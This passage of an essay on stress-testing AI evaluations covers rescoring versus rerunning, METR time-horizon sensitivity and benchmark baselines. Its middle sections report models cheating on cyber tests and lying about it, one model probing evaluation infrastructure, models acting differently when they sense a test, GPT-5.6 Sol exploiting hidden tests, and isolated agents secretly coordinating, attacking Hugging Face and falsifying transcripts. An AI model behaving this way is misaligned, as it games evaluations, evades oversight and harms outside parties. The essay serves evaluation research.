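These figures are calculated rather than measured on any agent, and they assume that steps are independent, which real steps rarely are. A wrong guess about what the user wants, for example, may spoil every step that follows. Shocks are still useful despite compounding. If the evaluator runs the full 100-step task under each shock, the result includes both the compounding and the recovery. The risk is in drawing conclusions about long tasks from tests of short ones.

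### Rescoring and rerunning

Many of the shocks that are easiest to apply involve recalculating the result from stored runs. This works only if the system would have behaved the same way under the new assumption.

Let S(a, T) be the score that assumption a gives to a record T of what the system did. T₀ is the record from the baseline, a₀, and T₁ is the record the system would have produced under the new assumption, a₁. Then

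effect from rescoring = S(a₁, T₀) − S(a₀, T₀)

effect from rerunning = S(a₁, T₁) − S(a₀, T₀)

The two differ by S(a₁, T₁) − S(a₁, T₀), the part caused by the system's changed behaviour. It is zero when the system can't know about the change, for example when an evaluator brings in a second judge after the conversations have ended. It may be large when the system can see the new rule or expects it. When METR recounted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs under other rules, for instance, it learned how those runs count under the other rules, but not how the model would have worked under them.

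Epstein (2026) rescored a wargame in *Thumb on the scale* and was careful about what the rescoring could show. In the game, players such as an AI laboratory, a regulator and a group of investigators respond to an AI security incident over six turns. A player proposes an action and states its odds of success. An adjudicator turns those odds into a difficulty, and a 20-sided die roll decides whether the action succeeds.

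Epstein took 378 actions from nine games adjudicated with a rulebook and had language models rule on them again with the same die rolls. A panel of four models reversed 40 outcomes, though the number of successes rose by only eight. He then checked whether the game's published findings would have survived. One finding, that the next generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work, appeared in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. It depended on only 15 rulings, and it also changed when Epstein ran the same single judge twice. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, appeared in all nine games the first time each adjudicator ruled, and in eight on one repeat.

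In a live game, a player whose plan failed on the second turn would probably try something else on the third. Epstein kept every later action as logged, so he calls his result "a first-order answer and not a replayed game". He had good reason to do this, because once players react, nobody can tell whether a different outcome on the fifth turn came from the ruling on that turn or from events three turns earlier. The players in these games also followed a fixed script, so even the original logs contain no reactions. Epstein, who founded a wargaming consultancy, released the work as a preprint without peer review.

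Any test of an agent involves a trade-off between rescoring a recorded run and rerunning the agent. Rescoring shows how changing one assumption affects the score of a fixed record. Rerunning also captures how the agent reacts to the change, but the results are noisier and their cause is less certain. A stress-test report should at least state which method produced each row, since readers will otherwise take a rescored figure as a prediction of what the system would do.

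### Systems that respond to the test

AI systems sometimes cheat on a test instead of doing the task as set. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cyber tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking, within stated limits. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules prohibited. No prompt encouraged cheating, but every model in the analysis attempted it in some runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter as well as capability.

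AISI found these attempts with a language model that read each run's full record of reasoning and actions. Its staff checked this monitor against cheating they had identified by hand, and they treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the models was less reliable because they did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

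AISI also has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results. That is reassuring about past scores, but transcript reading is hard to standardise. Two laboratories could run the same five shocks and get different results because one reads its transcripts more carefully. A shock can also change how much a model cheats. If a larger token budget raises the score by seven points, some of those points may come from the model having more time to look for a shortcut.

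One of AISI's examples shows a drawback of rescoring a test without its faulty tasks. A configuration mistake had made one task impossible. The model kept trying, and its attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside set off a security alert but did no damage. Dropping that task would have been the right way to estimate the model's hacking ability, but it would also have removed the clearest evidence of how the model behaves when it can't succeed.

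A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Suppose a system does something harmful in a share t of the runs that it recognises as tests and a share u of the others. If it recognises a share a of the evaluator's runs, then

measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model shows the behaviour being tested for in 1% of the runs it takes for tests (t) and 10% of the runs it doesn't (u), and that it takes 90% of the evaluator's runs for tests (a = 0.9). The evaluator measures a rate of 1.9%. Changing the judge, the token budget and the prompt might leave the rate near 2% every time, because all the setups look equally like tests. The report would then show a robust result that is too low by a factor of about five. To discover this, the evaluator has to change a. If more realistic surroundings lower a to 0.5, the measured rate rises to 5.5%, and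 a straight line through the two results reaches 10% at a = 0.

The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of a. According to Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, one of the main ways to detect whether a model recognises a test is to read its reasoning. Several models from 2026, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, speculated in their reasoning that they might be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and Apollo Research expects more capable models to conceal this better. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models reason about how to respond to a test, and may hide dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than they are.

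Ferrara would test for this directly and publish the results. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, borrows a term from the law on vehicle emissions. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected a laboratory test and reduced emissions until it was over. Ferrara's definition for AI has three conditions:

- Some property of the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use.
- The system behaves differently depending on that property, and neither the system nor its operator discloses this.
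- The average result on the test's stated criterion is better in tests than in use.

The definition excludes a model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test, and one that simply does worse on unfamiliar inputs. It still applies if nobody intended the difference, which may arise in training.

Ferrara proposes keeping the task the same and varying five kinds of cue, one at a time: the format of the prompt, technical signals such as standing instructions, who the user seems to be, how closely the inputs resemble known benchmarks, and signs of monitoring. This measures how sensitive the system is to each kind. If its behaviour changes sharply with one kind of cue and hardly at all with the rest, the system probably relies on that cue. He wants every published benchmark report to include this analysis, much as reports now include checks for test questions that leaked into the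 training data.

Ferrara criticises fixed reports, but his method in effect adds five more single shocks to one. He acknowledges that, like any such list, it would miss a cue outside its categories, and that he has not yet validated it. It could also miss a system that responds only when two cues occur together. A flat result might mean that the system doesn't respond to tests, or that it still recognised all the altered versions as tests.

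The evidence that models behave differently when tested is open to dispute. Ferrara cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one test and one real interaction, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the model can tell them apart, but not that it acts differently. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts a July 2025 criticism from AISI that many tests for deceptive plans rest on anecdotes and lack control conditions. In an Anthropic test where models resorted to blackmail, the researchers had deliberately closed off the other options. Such a test shows what a model can do under pressure, but without a comparison it provides little evidence of how often the model would do it elsewhere.

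### When isolated agents were not isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a difficult hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Almost no evaluation report would have listed the assumption that they would stay apart, but it failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

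Two features of the test contributed to the incident. First, some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Second, the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to measure what the agents could do. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often a released product would behave this way.

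The agents' behaviour also depended on how they expected OpenAI to score them. Many had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but kept working because they thought the scorer would also check how they had got it. It didn't. An evaluator who rescored the stored runs with and without such a check would learn how many passed under each rule, but not that expecting a check had led the agents to days of unauthorised activity.

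Communication gave the agents abilities that none of them had alone. According to METR, some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the others. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with that agent. Agents also adopted goals from one another, which OpenAI lists among the causes of the incident. A test of one well-isolated agent would have shown none of this, whatever shocks it included.

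The failure also undermines ordinary statistics. Evaluators calculate confidence intervals on the assumption that runs are independent. If n runs influence one another so that every pair has a correlation of ρ, they give as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. Nobody has measured the real correlation in this case, so the example shows only how quickly contact between agents can make an interval far too narrow.

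METR estimates that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Rescoring relies on transcripts, so an evaluator may need logs that the agents can't access.

Feedback between a system and its users is harder to see because it develops slowly. People who find an assistant reliable may stop checking its work, so the same error rate leads to more uncorrected mistakes a year later. Users who want to misuse it may share the prompts that work. A test with simulated users includes only the reactions the evaluator built in, and these can matter a lot, as they did in the Microsoft audit of GPT-5.5.

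### Evidence from outside the report

Most people who hold this view would keep publishing test results but give them less weight. They also want tests rerun in settings close to real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. The article also reports the view of Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, that testing whole systems and groups of agents adds many more sources of variance. Realistic reruns may therefore be more relevant but less precise.

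Proponents of this view also want monitoring to continue after release. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that governance should rest on ongoing evaluation because short tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world or its later effects. Monitoring can detect slow changes in how people use a system, as well as failures far too rare for a test of a few hundred runs to detect. However, it catches problems only after they have begun.

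A third proposal is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier, during development, in a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo Research therefore asks for the same access that employees have. It adds that many of the risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to offer this service.

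Current access falls well short of that. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, suggests that they often need at least 20. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, but Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure such access produces useful results.

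Incident records are the last part of the proposal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine serious misbehaviour. They would record which models were involved, the conditions, the active safeguards and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also look for the cause in training and check whether the planned fixes address it. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

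Good records would also preserve warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

### How much could fit in a table?

Advocates of fixed reports reply that this evidence is hard to compare. If one company records ten incidents and another records two, the first may have worse systems, more users or better monitoring. A fair comparison would need a common definition of an incident, the number of tasks the systems performed and an estimate of how many incidents each company misses. The evaluators NPR interviewed said that no standards govern how they work with companies or what their reports include.

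Investigations also depend on the company's cooperation. METR and Redwood staff spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Reports like this one cannot be used to rank several companies' systems.

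Many of the dynamics can also be tested as shocks. An evaluator can run tasks for longer, add agents, let them communicate, use impossible tasks or remove signs that the system is being tested. Each of these changes can have a baseline, a stated size and a row in the report, provided the evaluator reruns the system rather than just rescoring earlier results.

Choosing a large enough shock is difficult because feedback tends to have a threshold. Suppose every agent that joins a shared project has a 0.2% chance of drawing in each of the others. With 100 other agents, each participant recruits 0.2 more on average, and the project ends with one or two members. With 1,000, each recruits two at first, and the project can spread until few agents remain to join. These rates are invented, but they show why a test that goes from ten agents to 100 might find nothing. Measuring the spread at many different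 numbers of agents would be more informative than applying a single shock, and the evaluator would need a well-secured environment to do it.

No list can include a dynamic that nobody has thought of, which is the strongest reason to keep investigators and monitoring alongside it. But communication between supposedly isolated agents was already known by July. OpenAI's own staff had seen it in May, and an evaluator who knew that could have added a row for it to the next cyber test.

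## Do single shocks add up? The evidence from METR's time horizons

A report with one row for each shock is easiest to use if readers can add the rows together. METR's time horizons can be used to check this. In a post of 20 March 2026, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, under different analysis choices. It published results for some changes alone and some together. All the changes use stored runs, so every difference comes from the analysis.

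### From passes and failures to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as a way to express what AI systems can do in human terms. In the S-shaped curve behind it, a model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For each model, METR picks the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any success rate p:

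horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With a slope of 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

The suite has about 230 tasks, and none takes a human longer than 30 hours. Few are long enough to show where the success rate of a model as strong as Opus 4.6 falls below half. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon therefore depends more on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length than a weaker model's does.

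### The changes one at a time

The baseline uses all the tasks, the standard curve and the listed task lengths. In the table below, "calculated" marks a value worked out from METR's figures rather than published by METR.

| Single change | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Change | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 11 h 59 min | | Published |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% | Published |
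| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% | Published |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 21 min | −30% | Calculated |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10 h 10 min to 10 h 50 min | −10% to −15% | Calculated from the range for recent models |
| Weibull curve | about 11 h 10 min | −7% | Calculated |
| Success rate never above 99.5% | about 11 h 13 min | −6% | Calculated |

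METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. Removing the public ones usually changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6 is an exception, and its horizon falls by more. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

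The noise correction deals with errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates for untimed tasks fall within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Errors like this don't simply cancel out, because the longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. A model that solves those tasks therefore gets too much credit.

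Nobody can remove the noise directly, so METR uses a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds extra noise to the task lengths, makes 200 noisy copies of the data at each noise level, and refits the curve to every copy. It then fits the relation

horizon with extra noise = observed horizon × e^(bλ)

λ is the amount of noise added, as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and b measures how strongly noise inflates the horizon. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without noise. The 36% fall for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a b of about 0.45 (arithmetic).

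METR's statistician warns against putting much weight on these numbers, because the method extends a trend into a region with no data. When METR added as much noise as the data already had, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. The true correction for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% reduction. Capping tasks at eight hours addresses the same problem more simply. Some models kept horizons above eight hours even with the cap, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

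The other rows change the curve. METR tried 11 alternatives, across which the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. One alternative gives every model the same slope. Another multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even the easiest task occasionally fails. A third, the Weibull curve, comes from survival analysis and treats failing a task like a death. For these three, METR's text gives only the horizons with the noise correction and the percentage by which the correction changed each one. With a common slope, for example, the corrected horizon is 7 h 51 min, which is 6% lower than without the correction. Dividing by 0.94 gives an uncorrected horizon of about 8 h 21 min, give or take a few minutes because METR rounded the percentage.

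The common slope is a serious alternative to the standard method. METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve, and tested how well it predicted the results on the missing family. The common slope predicted those results best. METR did not spend long on each alternative, though, and says some may contain mistakes.

### The changes together

The next table compares METR's joint results with two predictions from the single changes. The first multiplies the percentage effects, and the second adds the effects in hours. All predictions are arithmetic, rounded to the nearest five minutes.

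| Changes made together | Joint result | Predicted by multiplying | Predicted by adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks, noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 4 h 35 min | 2 h 50 min |
| Same slope, noise correction | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 20 min | 4 h |
| Same slope, private tasks | about 5 h 45 min (calculated) | 5 h | 3 h 35 min |
| Weibull curve, noise correction | 6 h 49 min | 7 h 5 min | 6 h 50 min |
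| 99.5% ceiling, noise correction | 7 h 4 min | 7 h 10 min | 6 h 50 min |
| Private tasks, same slope, noise correction | 5 h 36 min | 3 h 10 min | −50 min |

Adding fails for the large changes. The three in the last row each remove between 3 h 38 min and 4 h 48 min from a baseline of just under 12 hours, so adding them gives a negative time horizon. Multiplying gives a positive horizon, but it is more than two hours too low. Either method works well for the Weibull curve and the 99.5% ceiling, because each hardly changes the horizon on its own.

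A buyer who required a horizon of at least four hours could have made the wrong decision by adding the first two effects. The sum gives a predicted horizon of 2 h 50 min, which fails the requirement, but the joint result of 5 h 20 min passes. Looking at shocks one at a time hid a large effect in the scanner example, whereas here adding the separate effects makes the result look more fragile than it is.

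The common slope and the noise correction overlap most. Giving every model the same slope lowers the horizon by more than three and a half hours on the original data, but raises it slightly after the noise correction, from 7 h 38 min to 7 h 51 min. This is probably because both changes address the same distortion. Errors in task lengths mix easy and hard tasks, which makes a model's fitted curve too flat and pushes its 50% point too far out. A slope based on every model's results is less prone to this distortion, so the noise correction has less to fix. METR also observes that the different curves agree much more closely after the correction.

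The effects of using only private tasks and correcting for noise may overlap, because both are largest when a model's horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. METR found that noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, when horizons were shorter. Removing the public tasks also shortens Opus 4.6's horizon, and the noise correction then lowers it by 26% instead of 36%.

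Results for pairs of changes would have made the prediction much more accurate. If the only interactions are between pairs, an evaluator can predict the effect of all three changes by multiplying the three pair results by the baseline and dividing by the three single results. This calculation gives about 6 h 20 min, which is 13% above the actual 5 h 36 min. The prediction from single changes was 3 h 10 min, more than 40% too low.

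The 80% horizon behaves differently. The noise correction raises it by 9%, from about 70 to 76 minutes, while using only private tasks lowers it to about 51. Multiplying the two effects gives a prediction of 56 minutes for both changes together, and adding them gives 58, while METR's joint result is 61. Single shocks can add up fairly well for one number in a report and badly for another, even when both come from the same curve.

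These results are weaker evidence than they might seem from the tables. METR chose to focus on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the end of the task suite and so most sensitive to analysis choices. Most of the joint results also rely on SIMEX. The effects of single shocks do fail to add up in the calculation, but the true horizon, free of errors in the task lengths, might respond differently.

### Better results, shorter horizon

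In another check, METR replaced every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The change could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because a steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures on them fit it very badly and the best fit is a flatter curve. The predicted failure rate on a one-minute task is about 2% with the slope and horizon of the original fit, and about 0.3% with the steeper curve that fits the improved record (arithmetic). But a flatter curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, where there are few results to constrain it, so it reaches 50% later. Once the short tasks contain no failures, the curve can be steep and the 50% horizon shrinks, while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

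Suppose someone claims that the model's 50% horizon is below ten hours. An evaluator looking for an adverse shock would naturally give the model more credit, but here more credit lowers the horizon and so supports the claim. Only Opus 4.6 showed a large fall of this kind. In its January note on the method's limits, METR describes a similar effect at the other end of the curve, where doing better on tasks that a model solves 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon. Evaluators should therefore test both directions whenever a change only requires recalculating the result.

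### When there is no result

One of METR's curves, LOESS, fits a separate short line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data, without assuming an overall shape for the curve. When METR combined it with the noise correction, some of the fitted curves never fell to 50%, so METR's table gives "NA" for the 50% horizon, although it does give an 80% horizon of 1 h 23 min. The standard curve always reaches 50% somewhere if success falls with task length, even if that point lies far beyond the longest task.

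The task contributor had the same problem with weak models. GPT-2 and two versions of GPT-3 had never solved a fully private task, so they had no horizon when the reanalysis used only those tasks, and *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* leaves them out of that part. A stress-test report needs a way to record such cases, because leaving the row out would hide that the suite is too easy or too hard for the model under that assumption.

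### A correction that changed the comparison

The March post followed the discovery of a mistake. Until 3 March, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, a technique known as regularisation. It maximised

10 × (fit to the data) − (sum of the squared slopes)

The penalty made all the curves a little too flat. Removing its effect lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. According to METR, the mistake had tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with less effect on those in between. It had also lowered 80% horizons for all models.

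The opposite effects probably arise because a flatter curve predicts more success on tasks beyond the horizon and less on tasks short of it. Most of the suite is beyond a weak model's horizon, so the fit compensates by moving that horizon down. For a strong model, most of the suite is short of the horizon, so the fit moves it up. A shock's effect on one model doesn't predict its effect on another, as in Gringras's study, where one scaffold made some models more sycophantic and others less.

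This matters when people use horizons to compare models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was double that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. The jump made progress seem to be accelerating. With private tasks only, the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 h 11 min. If the estimate for GPT-5.2 changes by 10% or less, as it does for most other models, the lead shrinks from 100% to somewhere between 10 and 35% (arithmetic).

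### GPT-5.6 Sol and the rule for cheating

In June 2026, a single scoring rule changed an estimate far more than any choice in the March post did. METR found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours. It rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the cheating runs and to over 270 hours, at least 24 times the lowest estimate, when METR counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far ahead of both, but a fair comparison would apply the same rule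 to their runs.

Discarding the cheating runs changes the scoring. It also changes the set of tasks, because it left METR with no data for several informative long ones. This helps explain why the 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

The rule for cheating probably also interacts strongly with the choice of curve. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times as long as the longest task in the suite, so it comes almost entirely from extending the curve. METR's March results suggest that the curve already matters for a model near the end of the suite, and it should matter much more for one so far past it. METR gave only one estimate for each cheating rule, so the size of the interaction can't be determined from its post. METR was right not to treat any of the three estimates as robust.

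### How wide is too wide?

METR's main reply to doubts about its analysis is that most reasonable alternative analyses give results within the published confidence intervals. Lee gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The lowest joint result in the March post, which combines private tasks, the 99.5% ceiling and the noise correction, is 5 h 9 min, just inside the interval.

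An alternative estimate that stays inside the interval is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval is calculated assuming the standard method. An estimate made with other assumptions has its own interval, and one centred on about five hours will have a lower end well below that. Readers who care about the low end of the range need to see those intervals too.

METR also argues that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. Resampling the tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, compared with about 1.5 for the different curves. Its private-task result supports this, since removing about 15% of the suite had a larger effect than any single change of curve. But resampling only draws on the kinds of task already in the suite, so it doesn't account for whole kinds of work the suite may leave out.

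METR has a better answer for people who follow the long-run trend. In its January note, METR says it aimed more to estimate how fast horizons grow than to measure any model's exact horizon, and the suite's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. Newsroom America describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months. At that rate, the 55% fall from combining private tasks with the noise correction works out to less than five months of progress. That hardly matters for a forecast a decade ahead, but it matters a good deal to someone who must decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

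The trend is reliable only if errors affect old and new models alike, and the regularisation mistake affected them differently. METR acknowledges a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025.

### What the critics dispute

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased, so we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

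A single shock can handle part of the complaint about the testers. If they were 25% slower than the relevant professionals on every task, dividing every task length by 1.25 would correct for this and divide every horizon by 1.25. The formula uses only the difference between log h and log t, so this correction multiplies exactly with the others. The baseline for Opus 4.6 would fall to about 9 h 35 min, and the result for private tasks to about 5 h 45 min (arithmetic). If the testers were slow only on some kinds of task, the effect would be harder to predict.

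Recalculating the time horizons can't answer the complaint that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the graph with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He reports that from June to October, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

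Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and has little to do with reliability. METR agrees that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But it says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. The March results somewhat strengthen Marcus's objection, because several changes that lower the 50% horizon raise the 80% horizon. Readers who care about reliability therefore can't use shocks to the 50% horizon to infer how robust the 80% horizon is.

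*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty is almost flat between two and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This complicates combining shocks as percentages, because a shock that halves a 20-minute horizon may reflect a much smaller change in ability than one that halves a ten-hour horizon. The 50% results for Opus 4.6 all lie above 30 minutes, where multiplying is a reasonable way to combine effects. Fithian's estimates also predicted unseen results better than the standard ones, so his method is a good candidate for a shock in future reports.

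### What would settle it

The evidence so far is enough to reject the general rule that single shocks add up, but it comes from one model, so we can't tell how often interactions are large. Kinniment and colleagues included robustness checks in METR's November update. The most useful next step would be to publish the joint results for many models in one table.

Testing combinations of analysis choices would take little computation. Four assumptions with two options each (the tasks, the curve, the noise correction and the rule for cheating) make 16 combinations per model. Eight of these include the noise correction, which requires 200 noisy copies at each of five noise levels. That comes to about 8,000 curve fits per model, or 160,000 for the 20 models in the March post. METR already does roughly 300,000 fits to reproduce its original results. It publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders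 could do much of this work.

The table should include an interval for each interaction. METR could resample the tasks many times and calculate all the combinations on each resample. Because every combination would use the same tasks, some of the sampling error would cancel out, much as it does when METR compares two models.

Evaluators would then need joint runs for other tests, particularly ones that vary the token budget and the scaffold. METR's March post doesn't cover these because it only reanalyses stored runs, and new runs cost far more. Evaluators could reasonably start with a few evaluations that use different kinds of task. If the joint results usually fell within the noise floor of what the single shocks predict, a short list of single shocks would be enough for most reports. If they often missed by as much as the common slope and the noise correction did, every report would need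 at least one joint row.

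## Does freezing the baseline help? The evidence from AI tests and banks

Evaluators measure every shock from a baseline, so whoever chooses the baseline influences every row of the report. Everyone agrees that it must stay fixed within one report, because if the token budget changes while the evaluator is replacing the judge, nobody can tell which change affected the score. People disagree about whether to freeze it across reports too, so that every developer starts from the same scaffold, token budget, tasks and judge from one year to the next.

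### What freezing gains and what it costs

Let f(M, B) be the score of model M under baseline B. Suppose one report covers an old model, M₀, under an old baseline, B₀, and the next covers a new model, M₁, under a new baseline, B₁. The change in score has two parts:

f(M₁, B₁) − f(M₀, B₀) = [f(M₁, B₀) − f(M₀, B₀)] + [f(M₁, B₁) − f(M₁, B₀)]

The bracket that uses only B₀ is the difference between the models, and the other is the effect of the new baseline on the new model. If the baseline is frozen, that effect is zero and readers can attribute the whole change to the model. Otherwise, someone has to run the new model under the old baseline to separate the two effects.

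Freezing the baseline has drawbacks, though. The baseline may describe a setup that few people use, and because assumptions interact, the shock sizes measured from it can then be wrong for everyone else. It may also fall behind ordinary practice as scaffolds improve and budgets grow. A developer that chooses the baseline can pick one that makes its model look good or the shocks look small.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

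ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and goals itself. Its score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people take. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

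The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve each game and writes its own notes to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter harness, a model can also use the memory features its developer built. Astra keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and compaction condenses long conversations.

The Standard harness therefore uses the same software for every model, while the Provider Adapter harness follows a common principle but may use different software for each company. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

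| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. The 62.7% comes from maximum effort and the 99.9% from two levels lower. With both at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2.

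The baseline also changes how important other assumptions appear. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points with the Standard harness and 0.6 with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator would correctly report that the result depends heavily on effort if they froze the Standard harness, and hardly at all if they froze the Provider Adapter. Scores near 100% also leave little room for improvement, which hides any further benefit from effort.

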